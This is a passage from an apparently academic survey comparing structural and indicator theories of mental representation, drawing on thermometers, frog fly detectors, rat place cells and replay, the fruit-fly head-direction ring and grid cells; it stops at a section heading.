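In an analog representation, one magnitude stands for another and rises or falls with it. Let m be the function from temperatures to the heights of liquid in a thermometer. For any two temperatures t₁ and t₂,

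if t₁ < t₂, then m(t₁) ≤ m(t₂)

Two temperatures may produce the same height if they differ by less than the thermometer's resolution, the smallest difference it can show. But a greater height always means a higher temperature. A thermometer can therefore move in steps of one degree and still be analog, just as an analog clock can tick once a second.

Maley also requires that the magnitudes already have the matching order. If a thermometer's heights were scrambled, like the shapes of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's strip, it would therefore be neither analog nor structural, even though we could invent a relation among the heights to match the order of the temperatures.

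Maley then adds dimensions. The height of the liquid in a thermometer varies over time. In a greyscale photograph, the grey level varies from left to right and from top to bottom, and it matches the light at the corresponding points of the scene. Many thermometers in a grid form a heat map, and many photographs in order form a video. Since distances and directions on a map also stand for distances and directions in the world, Maley finds no place in this series where a new kind of representation begins.

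The series is a good argument that a thermometer and a photograph preserve order in the same way. It is less convincing for place cells, which Maley also offers as an example. He says the cells' spatial structure preserves that of the environment, but, as Camp notes in her review, rats' place cells are not arranged like the places they stand for. Maley could use a different magnitude, such as how strongly two cells tend to activate each other or the number of links between them. But to choose one, we would have to find out which magnitude the rat's brain uses.

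The requirement that structure consist of magnitudes also has counterexamples, such as the family tree. A line between two names on the tree means that one person is the other's parent, so a reader can find a child's grandmother by following two lines upwards, even though the tree doesn't label her as the grandmother. The number of generations between two people is a magnitude, but being someone's parent is not. The family tree therefore meets Shea's definition of a structural representation but does not seem to be analog in Maley's sense.

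Maley says that a supposed structural representation that didn't preserve magnitudes would be some other type, perhaps symbolic, if it represented anything at all. We can adopt that usage, but then the claim that all structural representation is analog is partly a decision about the word "structural". In *Structural and Analog Representation*, a shorter statement of his view, Maley allows that examples of one kind without the other would help show how the two differ.

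### Operations on relations

Maley separates representations from the computations that act on them. An anemometer represents wind speed by how fast its head turns, and computes little more than a running average. The Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer, represented wind speed by the angle of a dial, and used thousands of moving parts to calculate when a bomber's crew should release their bombs. Maley counts both the turning speed and the dial angle as analog representations of wind speed, and says the devices differ in their computations. He could similarly describe the averaging reader and the planner as performing different computations on the activity and connections of the same cells.

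In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory agrees with Maley that a homomorphism is enough, since there is no reason to forbid two vehicles from having the same content. But he rejects Maley's main point, and thinks that analogue structure becomes structural representation only when some operation acts on the relations between vehicles and uses them to compute relations between their contents. He thinks that a component of language models called an attention head performs such an operation.

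On his view, the number of dimensions does not matter. A medium may vary along many dimensions while the operations that use it are sensitive to only a few. For example, a light meter could measure the total brightness of one of Maley's photographs. If we cut the photograph into small squares and shuffled them, the meter would give the same reading, but someone looking for a face would no longer find one. The two-dimensional arrangement was available to both consumers before the shuffling, but only the person looking for a face used it.

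This answers Maley's argument from the series of examples. Adding dimensions to a thermometer can produce a photograph, but not a mechanism that compares one part of the photograph with another. Maley can accept this, since he says that systems can exploit a correspondence when some mechanism detects the relation between two vehicles. He would count that mechanism as part of the computation, while Mallory includes it in the definition of "structural".

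Their disagreement about that word is therefore largely verbal, and Maley says the terminology is not the point. The classification of the bee dance is verbal in the same way, because writers who classify it differently can still agree about what the bees do. Shea calls the dance merely organized, and on Maley's definition it would be structural. Planer and Godfrey-Smith call it "encoded", a term they reserve for signals that follow a precise rule. Their example is an alarm call whose loudness in decibels is 110 minus the distance of the threat in metres, so a threat at 30 metres produces a call of 80 decibels. If louder calls only roughly meant closer threats, they would call the system organized.

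Planer and Godfrey-Smith also say that a system is organized only if a relation among signs plays a role in communication. They have in mind a monkey that responds more urgently to a louder call. The monkey doesn't have to compare two calls to do this, because it follows a graded rule, as Shea's bees do. So the requirement is consistent with Shea's claim that relations between dances play no role, although the two seem to conflict.

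Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary. Camp's doubt about whether the rat uses one map or a series of separate representations concerns a mechanism, and experiments could help resolve it. The same is true of Shea's claim that, on the standard description of the case, no bee compares two dances. Suppose biologists found that a watching bee stores one dance, compares it with the next and flies to the nearer source of nectar. Shea would have to reclassify the dance as structural for that bee. Maley could keep his classification but would need to add a comparison to his account of what the bee computes.

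## Whether shared structure explains success or fixes content better than covariance does

Some philosophers prefer the structural account because they think it solves two problems that the indicator account can't: explaining how content can affect what an animal does, and explaining why a vehicle has one content rather than another. If covariance solves both equally well, structuralists lose much of their reason for caring whether a vehicle is a map or a detector.

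### A tongue that snaps at nothing

If a researcher uses an electrode to make the frog's fly detector fire when there is no fly, the frog still snaps. The firing causes the snap through the cell's connections to the muscles, and those connections work the same way whether or not the firing has anything to do with flies. So it is hard to see what the firing's content could add to an explanation of the snap.

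O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, calls this the content causation problem. He sets it out as three claims that many philosophers accept but that cannot all be true:

- Mental states cause behaviour because of their contents.
- The brain's intrinsic properties do not determine those contents.
- The brain causes behaviour because of its intrinsic properties.

A thing's intrinsic properties, such as its shape, are those it has regardless of its surroundings. The most popular response has been to reject or modify the second claim and look for "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the head. Critics reply that this is not real content, because someone thinking about an apple is thinking about a fruit, not about the role that some state plays in her brain.

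O'Brien thinks resemblance solves the problem, because a vehicle that resembles its target reproduces the target's pattern inside the system, where it can affect behaviour. In a thermostat, changes in the metal strip's shape reproduce changes in temperature, so an engineer only has to connect the strip to the furnace.

To show that the thermostat works because of this correspondence, he compares two imaginary strips. The first bends in step with the temperature, although the temperature does not cause it to bend, and it would still control the furnace correctly. The second heats up with the room but keeps its shape, so it would not control the furnace correctly. He concludes that causal theories of content, among which he includes Dretske's, cannot explain how the thermostat works.

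This is a good argument against a theory that requires causation, but Dretske's definition of indication requires only covariance. The shape of the strip is what works the switch. It covaries perfectly with the temperature in the bending strip and not at all in the rigid one, so covariance gives the right answer in both cases. O'Brien replies that if indication need not be causal, Dretske's theory is close to a resemblance theory. That may be so, but then the thermostat gives us no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

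Resemblance faces the original difficulty too. Nirshberg and Shapiro imagine gluing the strip to a material that holds it in the same shape at every temperature. The furnace still responds to that shape as it did before. The strip's shape is an intrinsic property, but its resemblance to the temperature is a relation between the strip and the room, and the furnace would behave the same way without that resemblance.

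### Changing the map and changing the fit

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski avoid this difficulty by asking what causes success rather than what causes behaviour. They use the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation. On this theory, a variable X causes a variable Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X, and affected Y only through X, would change Y. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring a storm, so the needle's position does not cause the storm.

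They let X be the degree of similarity between a vehicle and its target, and Y the degree of success, such as how often a rat finds food. They then imagine putting a rat in a maze it has already learned and distorting the co-activation among its place cells by a chosen amount. If the rat relies on the similarity between its map and the maze, its success at finding food should fall in proportion to the distortion.

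Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the structure of the map determines how the rat acts, but not whether it succeeds. This is their reply to the possible objection that, since the experimenters have changed only the rat's brain, we could say that the map's structure causes success without mentioning its similarity to anything. A table with invented numbers illustrates their point. Suppose experimenters can give a rat either of two maps and put it in either of two mazes, and they count how often it finds food in ten attempts.

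| | In maze A | In maze B |
|---|---|---|
| Rat has a map of A | 9 | 3 |
| Rat has a map of B | 3 | 9 |

Replacing the map of maze A with the map of maze B changes what the rat does in both mazes, but the effect on success depends on the maze. Success falls from 9 to 3 in maze A and rises from 3 to 9 in maze B. If the experimenters change the map and the maze together, the rat acts differently but succeeds as often as before. Improving the fit between map and maze, however, raises success from 3 to 9 in either maze.

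Woodward expects a causal relationship to be systematic, so that we can work out which values of X go with which values of Y, and stable, so that it holds in a range of background conditions. The relationship between similarity and success meets both requirements, at least until the map becomes too detailed to be useful, while the relationship between the map's structure and success meets neither.

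Gładziejewski and Miłkowski have a good case that a relation between a vehicle and the world can cause success. A critic could still object that nobody can change the similarity by itself, since any change to it is also a change to the map or the maze. But the same is true of the pressure difference that drives water through a pipe. An engineer can change it only by changing the pressure at one end, and it still explains the flow.

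Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the same argument works for the fly detector. If we keep the cell firing but break its correspondence with flies, the frog still snaps but catches nothing. We can check this with the earlier example, in which a fly provided 10 units of energy and a snap used 1. The next table shows how many units the frog loses compared with making the better choice each time.

| | Fly present | No fly |
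|---|---|---|
| Cell fires and frog snaps | 0 | 1 |
| Cell is silent and frog waits | 9 | 0 |

Making a silent cell fire prevents a loss of 9 units if there is a fly and causes a loss of 1 if there is not. The effect of the firing on success depends on whether there is a fly, just as the effect of the map depends on the maze. The effect of the correspondence between firing and flies is much more consistent. If flies are present 10% of the time, the frog would lose an average of 0.9 units per moment with a cell that fired at random half the time. It would lose 0.18 with the cell in the earlier example, which fired for 90% of flies and in 10% of the moments without one, and nothing with a perfect detector.

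Nirshberg and Shapiro are right about this. The interventionist argument shows that a correspondence with the world can cause success, but covariance is also such a correspondence. The two experiments do differ, however. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's could in principle change the relations among the rat's cells without changing any cell's link to its own place. If the rat then failed to find a shortcut it had never used before, those links could not explain the failure. No such experiment is possible on a single fly detector. Structure can therefore explain some successes that covariance does not, but the case that it makes content a cause is no stronger than the case for covariance.

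### Success without content

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, accept that similarity can cause success but deny that this gives anything in the brain content. They point out that someone can use the level of the tide to make a claim about the position of the Moon, because the two correspond. Her claim can be true or false, but the tide itself is neither, and it does not describe the Moon.

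They also imagine a machine that tries keys in a lock, moving to the next key when resistance stops one from turning. The machine responds to a mismatch and corrects it, although nothing in it represents the lock. So a system can detect its own errors without having states that misrepresent the world.

Lee and Calder agree that similarity alone is not enough for content. They think content comes from the part a component plays in a task. A rat finds its way through a maze to the extent that its internal map matches the maze, so calling the map accurate or inaccurate describes how the map, the maze and the rat's success are related. We call a tourist's map accurate for the same reason. If someone insists that only people can give things content, Lee and Calder are happy to say that the rat's map has "schmontent" instead, because they think this would preserve almost everything that matters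 for scientific explanation.

The machine with the keys is a problem for this reply. The machine's success also depends on how well a component matches something in the world, but it would be odd to call a key that doesn't fit "inaccurate". Lee and Calder can exclude the key because it is not decoupled from the lock. But decoupling is not a structural property, and the capacitor in Facchin's smoke alarm seems to have it too. So whatever turns a useful match into content does not seem to be specific to structural representations.

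These arguments also assume that cognitive scientists want to explain success, which Rupert disputes in his review of Shea. A defender could reply that when behaviour neither succeeds nor fails, the representations behind it have kept contents they acquired in more successful activities. Rupert doubts that Shea can say this, because on Shea's theory two states belong to the same type only if the system processes them in the same way. The processing behind a delusion, for example, may be very different from the processing behind successful activities. If Rupert is right, success can ground only some of the contents that scientists need, and this limit applies equally to maps and detectors.

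### A fly, or a fly or a pellet

Structure is also supposed to fix a vehicle's content better than covariance does. The standard difficulty for the indicator account is the disjunction problem. Whenever we want to say that a vehicle misrepresents something, someone can describe its content more broadly, as "this or that", so that the representation is accurate.

Suppose children are flicking pellets across the pond, and the frog's cell fires only for flies and pellets, which never come at the same moment. When it fires, the probability of a fly is 0.7 and the probability of a pellet is 0.3. Neither is certain, but it is certain that there is a fly or a pellet:

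P(fly or pellet | firing) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

On Dretske's original definition, the cell therefore indicates "a fly or a pellet", and a pellet that sets it off is not an error.

Facchin describes a revised definition that only requires a signal to make something more probable, but this does not settle which content the signal has either. Suppose that at an average moment the probability of a fly is 0.1 and that of a pellet is 0.05. When the cell fires, the probability of a fly rises to 0.7, that of a pellet to 0.3, and that of one or the other from 0.15 to 1. Since all three probabilities rise, Dretske also has to appeal to what the cell was recruited to indicate.

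A structuralist may hope that shared structure fixes content better than covariance does. A single cell only has to fire at the right moments, but a map has to match its target in many ways at once, so fewer things should fit it. The usual objection is that structural similarity is too common to rule out many candidates.

### Four objects and four cities

In *Languages of Art*, Nelson Goodman pointed out that cars from the same assembly line closely resemble one another, but none of them is a picture of the others. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington represents the Duke, but the Duke does not represent the portrait, although they resemble each other equally. Everything resembles itself, but things rarely represent themselves. O'Brien replies that these objections refute only the view that resemblance is enough for representation, and that a vehicle must also change how its user is disposed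 to behave towards the object. The portrait can affect how someone thinks of the Duke, which gives the representation its direction. The reply is sound, but a defender of indicators can give it too, since covariance also runs in both directions and needs a user.

The mathematician Max Newman made a more radical objection in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. We can pair a cup, a key, a coin and a spoon, in that order, with Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Cairo, and say that one object "outranks" another whenever its city lies farther north. This relation among the objects corresponds perfectly to "is north of" among the cities, although the objects have nothing to do with the cities. All 24 ways of pairing the objects with the cities produce such a relation. If we are told only that some relation among the objects mirrors a relation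 among the cities, we learn only that there are as many objects as cities.

O'Brien and Opie exclude invented relations such as "outranks" by requiring physical relations among the vehicles, but physical relations can also match more than one structure. Suppose the cup is the heaviest of the objects, followed by the spoon, the key and the coin. "Heavier than" is a physical relation, and it matches "is north of" if we pair the cup with Oslo, the spoon with Berlin, the key with Rome and the coin with Cairo. With another pairing, it matches the order of the cities' populations. Any ranking of four things matches any other if we are free to choose the pairing.

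Richer relations are harder to match by accident. Four cities have six distances between them, and so do four objects on a table. If we dropped the objects at random, the two sets of distances would hardly ever be in the same proportions, however we paired objects with cities. So structure does narrow down what a vehicle could represent, especially when the relations are physical and numerous.

But this rarely leaves only one candidate. In an example from Nirshberg and Shapiro, a map of Madison happens to fit the city of Waterbury as well. Less detailed maps fit more places, so a rough map of a small town might also fit an amusement park or the floor plan of an office. More detail reduces accidental matches, but the map would still fit another town with the same layout.

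### What use selects

Cummins accepts this result, since on his 1996 theory a map represents everything that shares its structure. Nirshberg and Shapiro object that content this indeterminate cannot explain behaviour. That does not seem to follow. A driver with the map gets home because the streets of Madison have the layout that the map shows, and this is a good explanation even if Waterbury's streets have the same layout. The explanation requires only that she is using the map in Madison.

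Lee and Calder make a similar point by distinguishing a representation's target from its content. Suppose a rat learns one maze and then uses its old map in another. The target is the new maze, because the rat is using the map to navigate it. The content is the layout of the old maze. The map is accurate to the extent that the two agree, so the distinction allows for error. But the rat would succeed in any maze with the right layout, so the conditions for success don't explain why the map represents the old maze in particular. To explain that, we have to mention the map's history.

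Structuralists who want more definite contents therefore add something to structure. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto describe two main proposals. On the first, a map represents whatever its user applies it to. On the second, it represents whatever learning or evolution selected it to deal with. Lee and Calder suggest that a structuralist could also adopt a hybrid account, in which structure explains why a vehicle is a representation, and a theory such as teleosemantics, which bases content on biological function, explains what it represents. This is consistent, but it gives up the claim that structure fixes content better than covariance does. It also takes on the problems of the theory it borrows. For example, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto think teleosemantics cannot settle whether the frog's cell represents food or just something small and dark.

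Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that how a representation is used matters as much on the structural account as on the indicator account. A bimetallic strip in a washing machine will not keep a room warm, however well its shape matches the temperature. The strip controls a room's temperature only because someone built it into a thermostat. They add that an indicator, or a set of indicators, would have served the thermostat equally well, and they ask why anyone should then prefer resemblance.

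They are right that both accounts need use. But use alone cannot fix content, because it has to select from relations that already exist. No engineer could build a working thermostat around the glued strip, whatever she connected it to. In Shea's theory, use selects whichever correlation or structural correspondence best explains the system's success. Exploitation fixes content in both cases, but a system may exploit either a cell's covariance with flies or a correspondence between the links among its cells and the layout of a track. Which relation it exploits depends on the system, so neither account can settle it in advance.

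A set of indicators would therefore do just as well in some systems, such as a simple thermostat, but not in others. The surveyor who wanted to know the distance between the well and the oak could not have learned it from a lamp for each place. The structural and indicator accounts can both appeal to use, but that does not make her map and her lamps the same kind of thing.

The way a structural representation is used also may not settle its content. The rat in the earlier example has a planner that counts the links between cells, with one link for each metre. Suppose the rat has always run on dry ground at half a metre per second, so that each link corresponds to one metre and also to two seconds of running. Then part of its territory floods. One route to food is now three metres of dry ground, and the other is two metres of mud, where the rat can run at only 0.2 metres per second.

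| | Links | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry route | 3 | 3 m | 6 s |
| Muddy route | 2 | 2 m | 10 s |

The planner chooses the muddy route because it has fewer links. If the links represent distance, the map is correct and the rat has failed to allow for the mud, but if they represent time, the map is wrong. We cannot tell from the rat's choice which they represent, because the planner would count two links either way.

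On Shea's theory, what the links represent depends on why the rat's reliance on the planner became established. If the reason was that quick journeys kept the rat away from predators, the links represent time. If the reason was that short journeys saved energy, and the saving depended on the distance, they represent distance. But if both benefits mattered equally, the rat's history might not settle which relation the links represent. The structuralist would then face the same kind of problem as Dretske, with a choice between two relations instead of between flies and pellets.

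## Whether brains use the relations among their cells

The rat that plans by counting links between its cells is hypothetical, but researchers have found many cases in real brains where relations among cells mirror relations in the world. Showing that a brain uses those relations is harder, and the clearest case so far comes from the fruit fly.

### The fly's compass

The fly's brain contains a ring of tissue called the ellipsoid body. At any moment, the compass cells in one part of the ring are much more active than the rest, and this bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported this in 2015, after imaging the brains of flies that walked on a ball with their heads held still.

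The ring's 16 wedges together cover every direction, so each stands for about 22.5 degrees. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* gives Seelig and Jayaraman's measurements of the bump's width. It averaged about 82 degrees when the fly saw a single bar and 85 degrees when it saw a panorama, nearly four wedges in each case.

While the bar is in view, the indicator account explains the ring well, because each wedge becomes active when the bar is in a certain direction. But *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* describes how the bump persists in darkness, when the fly has no landmark to show which way it is facing, and still shifts when the fly turns.

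According to *Coordination through Inhibition*, nearby compass cells excite one another, which sustains the bump of activity, and inhibition across the whole ring stops it from spreading. Other cells, which link each compass cell to its neighbours on both sides, move the bump. In the model in *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, a turn strengthens the signals from these cells on one side and weakens them on the other. The compass cells one wedge further round then receive more excitation, and the bump shifts towards them.

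Number the wedges from 1 to 16. Write h for the wedge where the bump is now, k for the number of wedges' worth of turning, and h′ for the wedge where the bump ends up. Then

h′ = h + k (minus 16 if the sum is more than 16)

If the bump is at wedge 15 and the fly turns by 67.5 degrees, the bump moves three wedges, to wedge 2. This is a simulation under Cummins's 1989 theory, because the ring's states follow one another in the same order as the fly's headings.

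The connections between neighbouring wedges make this possible. If the cells that carry the bump from wedge 5 to wedge 6 were rerouted to wedge 9, each wedge could still respond to its own direction with a bar in view. But when the fly turned in the dark, its compass would jump 90 degrees at wedge 5 instead of moving 22.5.

An experiment without that surgery has shown that the ring's next state depends on its own activity. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to create a bump at a chosen place in the brains of tethered, flying flies. The artificial bump replaced the natural one, and the circuit then maintained and moved it much like a natural bump. The ring therefore does not need a landmark to have caused its present state. However, the experiment left the connections between the wedges unchanged, so it tested the relations only indirectly.

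Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list another sign that the cells interact. When a fly sees two competing objects, the bump locks onto one and only occasionally switches to the other. Sixteen unconnected detectors would respond to both. This is weaker evidence for structure than the bump's movement in darkness, because the cells could compete in this way even if their connections did not reflect the order of the directions.

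The bump also covaries with the fly's heading in the dark, and a defender of indicators can argue that this covariation may determine what each wedge represents. But it persists in the dark only because the connections among the wedges match the order of the directions, so each cell's response to landmarks cannot explain it.

Mammals have head-direction cells that behave similarly, and their activity also tracks the animal's movements in darkness. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that researchers have not yet been able to measure how these cells are connected. The evidence for a ring in mammals therefore comes from the cells' activity.

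### Sequences before a choice

When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in the order it would cross their fields if it were moving. These sequences, called replay, often occur during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* puts the length of a replay at about 50 to 100 milliseconds. In one recent experiment, the replayed position moved along the track at around 10 metres per second, roughly 20 times the rats' running speed.

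Facchin once argued that every detector mirrors its target in the timing of its states, but he abandons that argument in *Neural Representations Unobserved*. Replay is a problem for it. Such off-line activity helps the animal without matching the timing of events in the world, so the animal's success cannot depend on that match. But a replay can still mirror the order of places along a path.

Sequences also occur while a rat is choosing. Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus as rats ran through a T-shaped maze. *Forward and Backward Inference in Spatial Cognition* reports that when the rats reached the decision point, the places their cells represented swept mostly ahead of them. *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* reports that some replays began where the rat had paused, moved towards a goal and were related to the path it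 was about to take.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski set three conditions for the off-line use of a structural representation. The system must change the representation from within, it must use the results for some purpose such as choosing a route, and its success must depend on how closely those changes resemble what would happen in the world. The recordings are good evidence for the first condition only. A rat might already have chosen its path, and that choice might have produced the sequence.

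On Shea's view, when one cell activates another in such a sequence, that step represents that the two cells' places are near each other. This is right only if some later process depends on which cell activates which. Recordings alone cannot establish that dependence, and the order of firing may have more than one origin. Dragoi and Tonegawa found that place cells can fire in sequence for places the animal has not yet visited. Some relations among cells may therefore exist before the cells acquire their places.

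### Stimulating cells and interrupting ripples

*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* reports that stimulating a small number of place cells with light biased animals' behaviour in a memory task. The stimulated cells had fields at important locations in a virtual environment. The result is good evidence that the brain uses its place cells. But it fits the indicator account, since a consumer that treated each cell as a sign of one place would also respond to the stimulation.

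Other researchers have interfered with whole ripples. They usually test rats on a W-shaped track, where a rat must alternate between the two outer arms and return to the centre arm after each visit. On an outbound trial, the rat has to remember which outer arm it last visited. An inbound trial is easier, because the rat can learn a fixed turn for each arm.

In 2012 Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples in awake rats as they learned this task. The rats did worse on outbound trials, although their place fields were intact. In 2019 Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues made ripples last longer, and their rats learned a spatial alternation task better.

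These results show that ripples matter, but they don't show that the order of firing within them matters. Cutting a ripple short removes spikes as well as their order, and prolonging one adds spikes. If the brain used ripples only to strengthen its memories of separate places, both manipulations could still have the effects observed.

### Disturbing the order of firing

Two later experiments came closer to separating the order of cells' firing from their activity. Both concern the theta rhythm, which runs at about eight cycles per second in a moving rat's hippocampus. In each cycle, place cells typically fire in sequence, from those for locations near the rat to those for locations ahead of it.

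In 2023, Liu, Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues disturbed the fine timing of place cells while rats ran through a new maze. The cells' spatial tuning and firing rates stayed the same, but their sequences broke down. When the rats later slept, cells that had been active together in the maze were active together again during ripples, but not in the order of the path. Neuroscience News reprints the team's summary in *Unlocking the Dual Memory Codes of the Hippocampus*.

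Rats with this disturbance could still learn to prefer a place where they had been rewarded, but they did badly at a foraging task in which they had to find a new path each day. A structuralist would expect this, because a rat can connect a place with a reward using a cell, or a group of cells, that indicates the place, but it needs to know how places are connected to work out a new route. The results also make general damage to the hippocampus a less likely explanation, because that should have impaired both kinds of learning.

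Joshi and colleagues describe the second, more recent experiment in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*. They stimulated cells in the medial septum, which helps drive the theta rhythm, during each rising phase of the rhythm. They did this only while the rats were running in the first and last thirds of each session. On the W-track, they compared four rats with eight controls, four of which came from an earlier study.

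To measure the disruption, they compared the delay between two cells' firing when stimulation was on with the delay when it was off. One delay explained about 9% of the variation in the other in the control rats, and 0.5% in the stimulated rats. The controls learned to avoid the outer arm they had just visited, but the stimulated rats returned to it about as often as chance would predict. The stimulated rats were significantly less accurate than the controls on outbound trials (p = 0.01) but not on inbound trials (p = 0.126).

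The stimulation had no detectable effect on where cells fired. On a straight track, the researchers compared 35 cells from stimulated rats with 43 from controls and found no difference in the stability of their place fields. After a reviewer objected that they had included too few cells, they relaxed their criteria, compared 47 cells with 147, and got the same result. But a change could still go undetected in a few dozen cells.

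All these manipulations altered more than the relations among cells.

| Manipulation | Relations it disturbed | What else it changed | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting ripples | Order of replay | Number of spikes in each ripple | Worse on outbound trials |
| Disturbing place-cell timing (Neuroscience News) | Sequences while running and in later replay | The way place fields shift with experience | Worse at finding new paths, but normal place preference |
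| Stimulating the septum (Joshi and colleagues) | Sequences while running | Strength of the theta rhythm, number of spikes, possibly timing in other brain areas | Worse on outbound trials |

The two experiments on theta also produced different results for replay. Liu and colleagues found that replay lost its order, while Joshi and colleagues found no change in how often ripples occurred, how long they lasted or how replay moved through space. If the second result is right, a rat can have normal replay and still fail to learn. This suggests that the rats' difficulty came from what happened while they ran, though it does not show that replay is useless.

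One reviewer of the study suggested that the stimulated rats had a problem with working memory rather than with the map, and could not remember which arm they had come from. The reviewer also noted that theta did not fully recover on the W-track when stimulation was off. So it is unclear whether the early disruption prevented the rats from forming normal sequences or the stimulation had an effect that lasted into the next few minutes.

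A more general problem is that the timing of a single cell can carry information about position. As a rat crosses a place field, the cell fires at earlier and earlier points in the theta cycle (phase precession), so a consumer could use that cell's timing to tell how far through the field the rat is. An experiment that scrambles the timing may remove this information too, even if the cell's average firing at each place looks unchanged. The behavioural effect could then come from worse indicators rather than damaged relations.

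*Direct Entorhinal Control of CA1 Temporal Coding*, by Guardamagna, Chadney and colleagues, reports that silencing a direct input to the hippocampus removed phase precession in individual cells but improved the coordination of sequences across cells, and hardly changed spatial coding. A structuralist needs nearly the reverse manipulation, one that disrupts the sequences and preserves the timing of single cells. If rats navigated normally with this input silenced, loss of phase precession would be a less plausible explanation of the deficits in the other experiments.

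### A torus that persists in sleep

Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus and connected to it. Each one fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing but different offsets. When the rat moves by one full spacing along the lattice, every cell in the module returns to the activity it had before.

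The module's activity therefore repeats, like the pattern on a tiled floor. Opposite edges of a tile correspond to the same activity, so we can join them. Joining one pair makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. In 2022 Gardner and colleagues recorded from hundreds of grid cells at once and found that each module's activity lay on a torus. Each cell kept its position on the torus when the rat moved to a different environment and when it slept.

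The torus in a running rat adds little to what the separate cells already show. If each cell independently fired on its own lattice, their combined activity would still form a torus. The torus in sleep is more informative because the rat's position isn't driving the cells then. Something in the brain, probably the connections among the cells, is keeping their relations fixed. We would expect this if grid cells work like a two-dimensional version of the fly's ring, with the animal's movements pushing a bump of activity across the torus.

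It is less clear whether other parts of the brain use the shape. A room is not a torus, and one module cannot distinguish places a full spacing apart, although several modules together can. In one dimension, two modules with spacings of 40 and 50 centimetres return to the same joint state only every 200 centimetres. Another part of the brain could obtain the rat's position by learning what each joint state stands for, without responding to the toroidal shape itself.

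In an experiment described by the University of Oslo, Lepperød and colleagues used light to make septal cells impose a new rhythm on the entorhinal cortex. The grid cells followed the new rhythm and lost their phase precession, but kept their spatial firing patterns. The relations that put a cell at a certain point on the torus therefore seem to differ from those that determine when it fires within a theta cycle. If so, an experiment on one set of relations would not show whether the brain uses the other.

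### Neighbours in the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex (V1) is laid out like a distorted map of the visual field, whereas place cells are not laid out like the places they stand for. If one cell in V1 lies to the left of another, it usually responds to something further to one side of the scene. The V1 map contains smaller ones, in which nearby columns of cells respond to edges at similar angles. Piccinini counts V1 and the body maps in the sensory and motor cortex as structural representations.

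Facchin accepts that these maps look like their targets, but denies that the brain uses the resemblance. A cell affects behaviour through its inputs, its firing and its connections to other cells. He argues that if we could move the cells of V1 around while keeping all of these the same, the animal would behave as before.

His experimental evidence comes from rats that Hartmann and colleagues fitted with infrared sensors in 2016. The sensors covered all directions and sent signals to the part of the cortex that maps the rat's body. In some rats the connections followed the map's layout, so that a forward-facing sensor stimulated the area for the head, while in others they did not. All the rats eventually learned to tell infrared lights apart well, but those whose sensors matched the map learned faster.

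The experiment does not isolate the effect of adjacency. As Facchin acknowledges, it changed which sensors supplied each cell as well as the match between the sensors and the map. The difference in speed may also matter more than he allows. Neighbouring cells in the cortex tend to have more connections with one another, so a layout that suits those connections could help a rat learn. In that case, the distances between cells would matter only because they affect the connections the rat uses.

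Placing cells close together could have other benefits, such as saving energy or shortening the paths that signals travel. None of these requires a downstream process to use the distance between two cells. Unless we find a process that does, the picture-like layout of V1 is poor evidence that V1 is a structural representation. The brain might still use V1's connections as a structural representation, but the layout alone wouldn't show this.

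### Have neural representations been observed?

In 2018 Thomson and Piccinini argued that neuroscientists have observed and manipulated neural representations in the laboratory. Facchin agrees that if structural representations are parts of the brain's mechanisms, it should be possible to observe them, but he argues that researchers have not done so.

These claims are compatible. Thomson and Piccinini's account does not depend on structural similarity, and Facchin accepts that researchers have found indicators in the brain. But like Ramsey, he doubts that an indicator is a representation in any robust sense. Whether the two sides disagree about a given recording therefore depends on whether they count indicators as representations.

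Facchin argues against the view that cognitive neuroscience explains behaviour by describing physical mechanisms, and that structural representations are the parts of those mechanisms that carry content. He says that no candidate fits. A single cell's response has no parts that stand for parts of its target. Nobody thinks, for example, that the first spike in a burst represents the left end of a bar. The different activity patterns of a group of cells cannot be parts of one vehicle, because they never exist at the same time. He concludes that defenders of this view must give up either their mechanisms or their representations. They could still use neural maps as a convenient description of the brain, but the maps would no longer be real parts of it.

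Facchin's objection about adjacency does not apply to place cells, because the relation that matters there is which cell activates which, and changing it would change what the circuit does. He objects instead that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so they do not map one-to-one onto places. He adds that when the rat is planning off-line, its surroundings cannot settle which of these a cell stands for.

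But other cells might make clear what an ambiguous cell represents, just as a sentence usually makes clear what an ambiguous word means. A cell that responds to both a place and a smell, for example, might have a clear role in a sequence whose other cells all respond to places along one path. It is also doubtful that the parts of a vehicle must exist at the same time. The words of a spoken sentence occur one after another, yet their order affects what the sentence means. Facchin mentions that some philosophers are developing accounts on which a thing can have parts at different times. If one of these accounts is right, a replay lasting a tenth of a second could be a single vehicle.

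The fly's ring is harder for Facchin to dismiss. Its wedges all exist at once, each has its own direction, and the connections between them determine what happens next. He could say the ring is still only an indicator, because the fly's own movements continue to drive it in the dark. That would be a reason to deny that the ring is fully decoupled from its target, but not that it uses relations among its cells.

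### An experiment that would change only the relations

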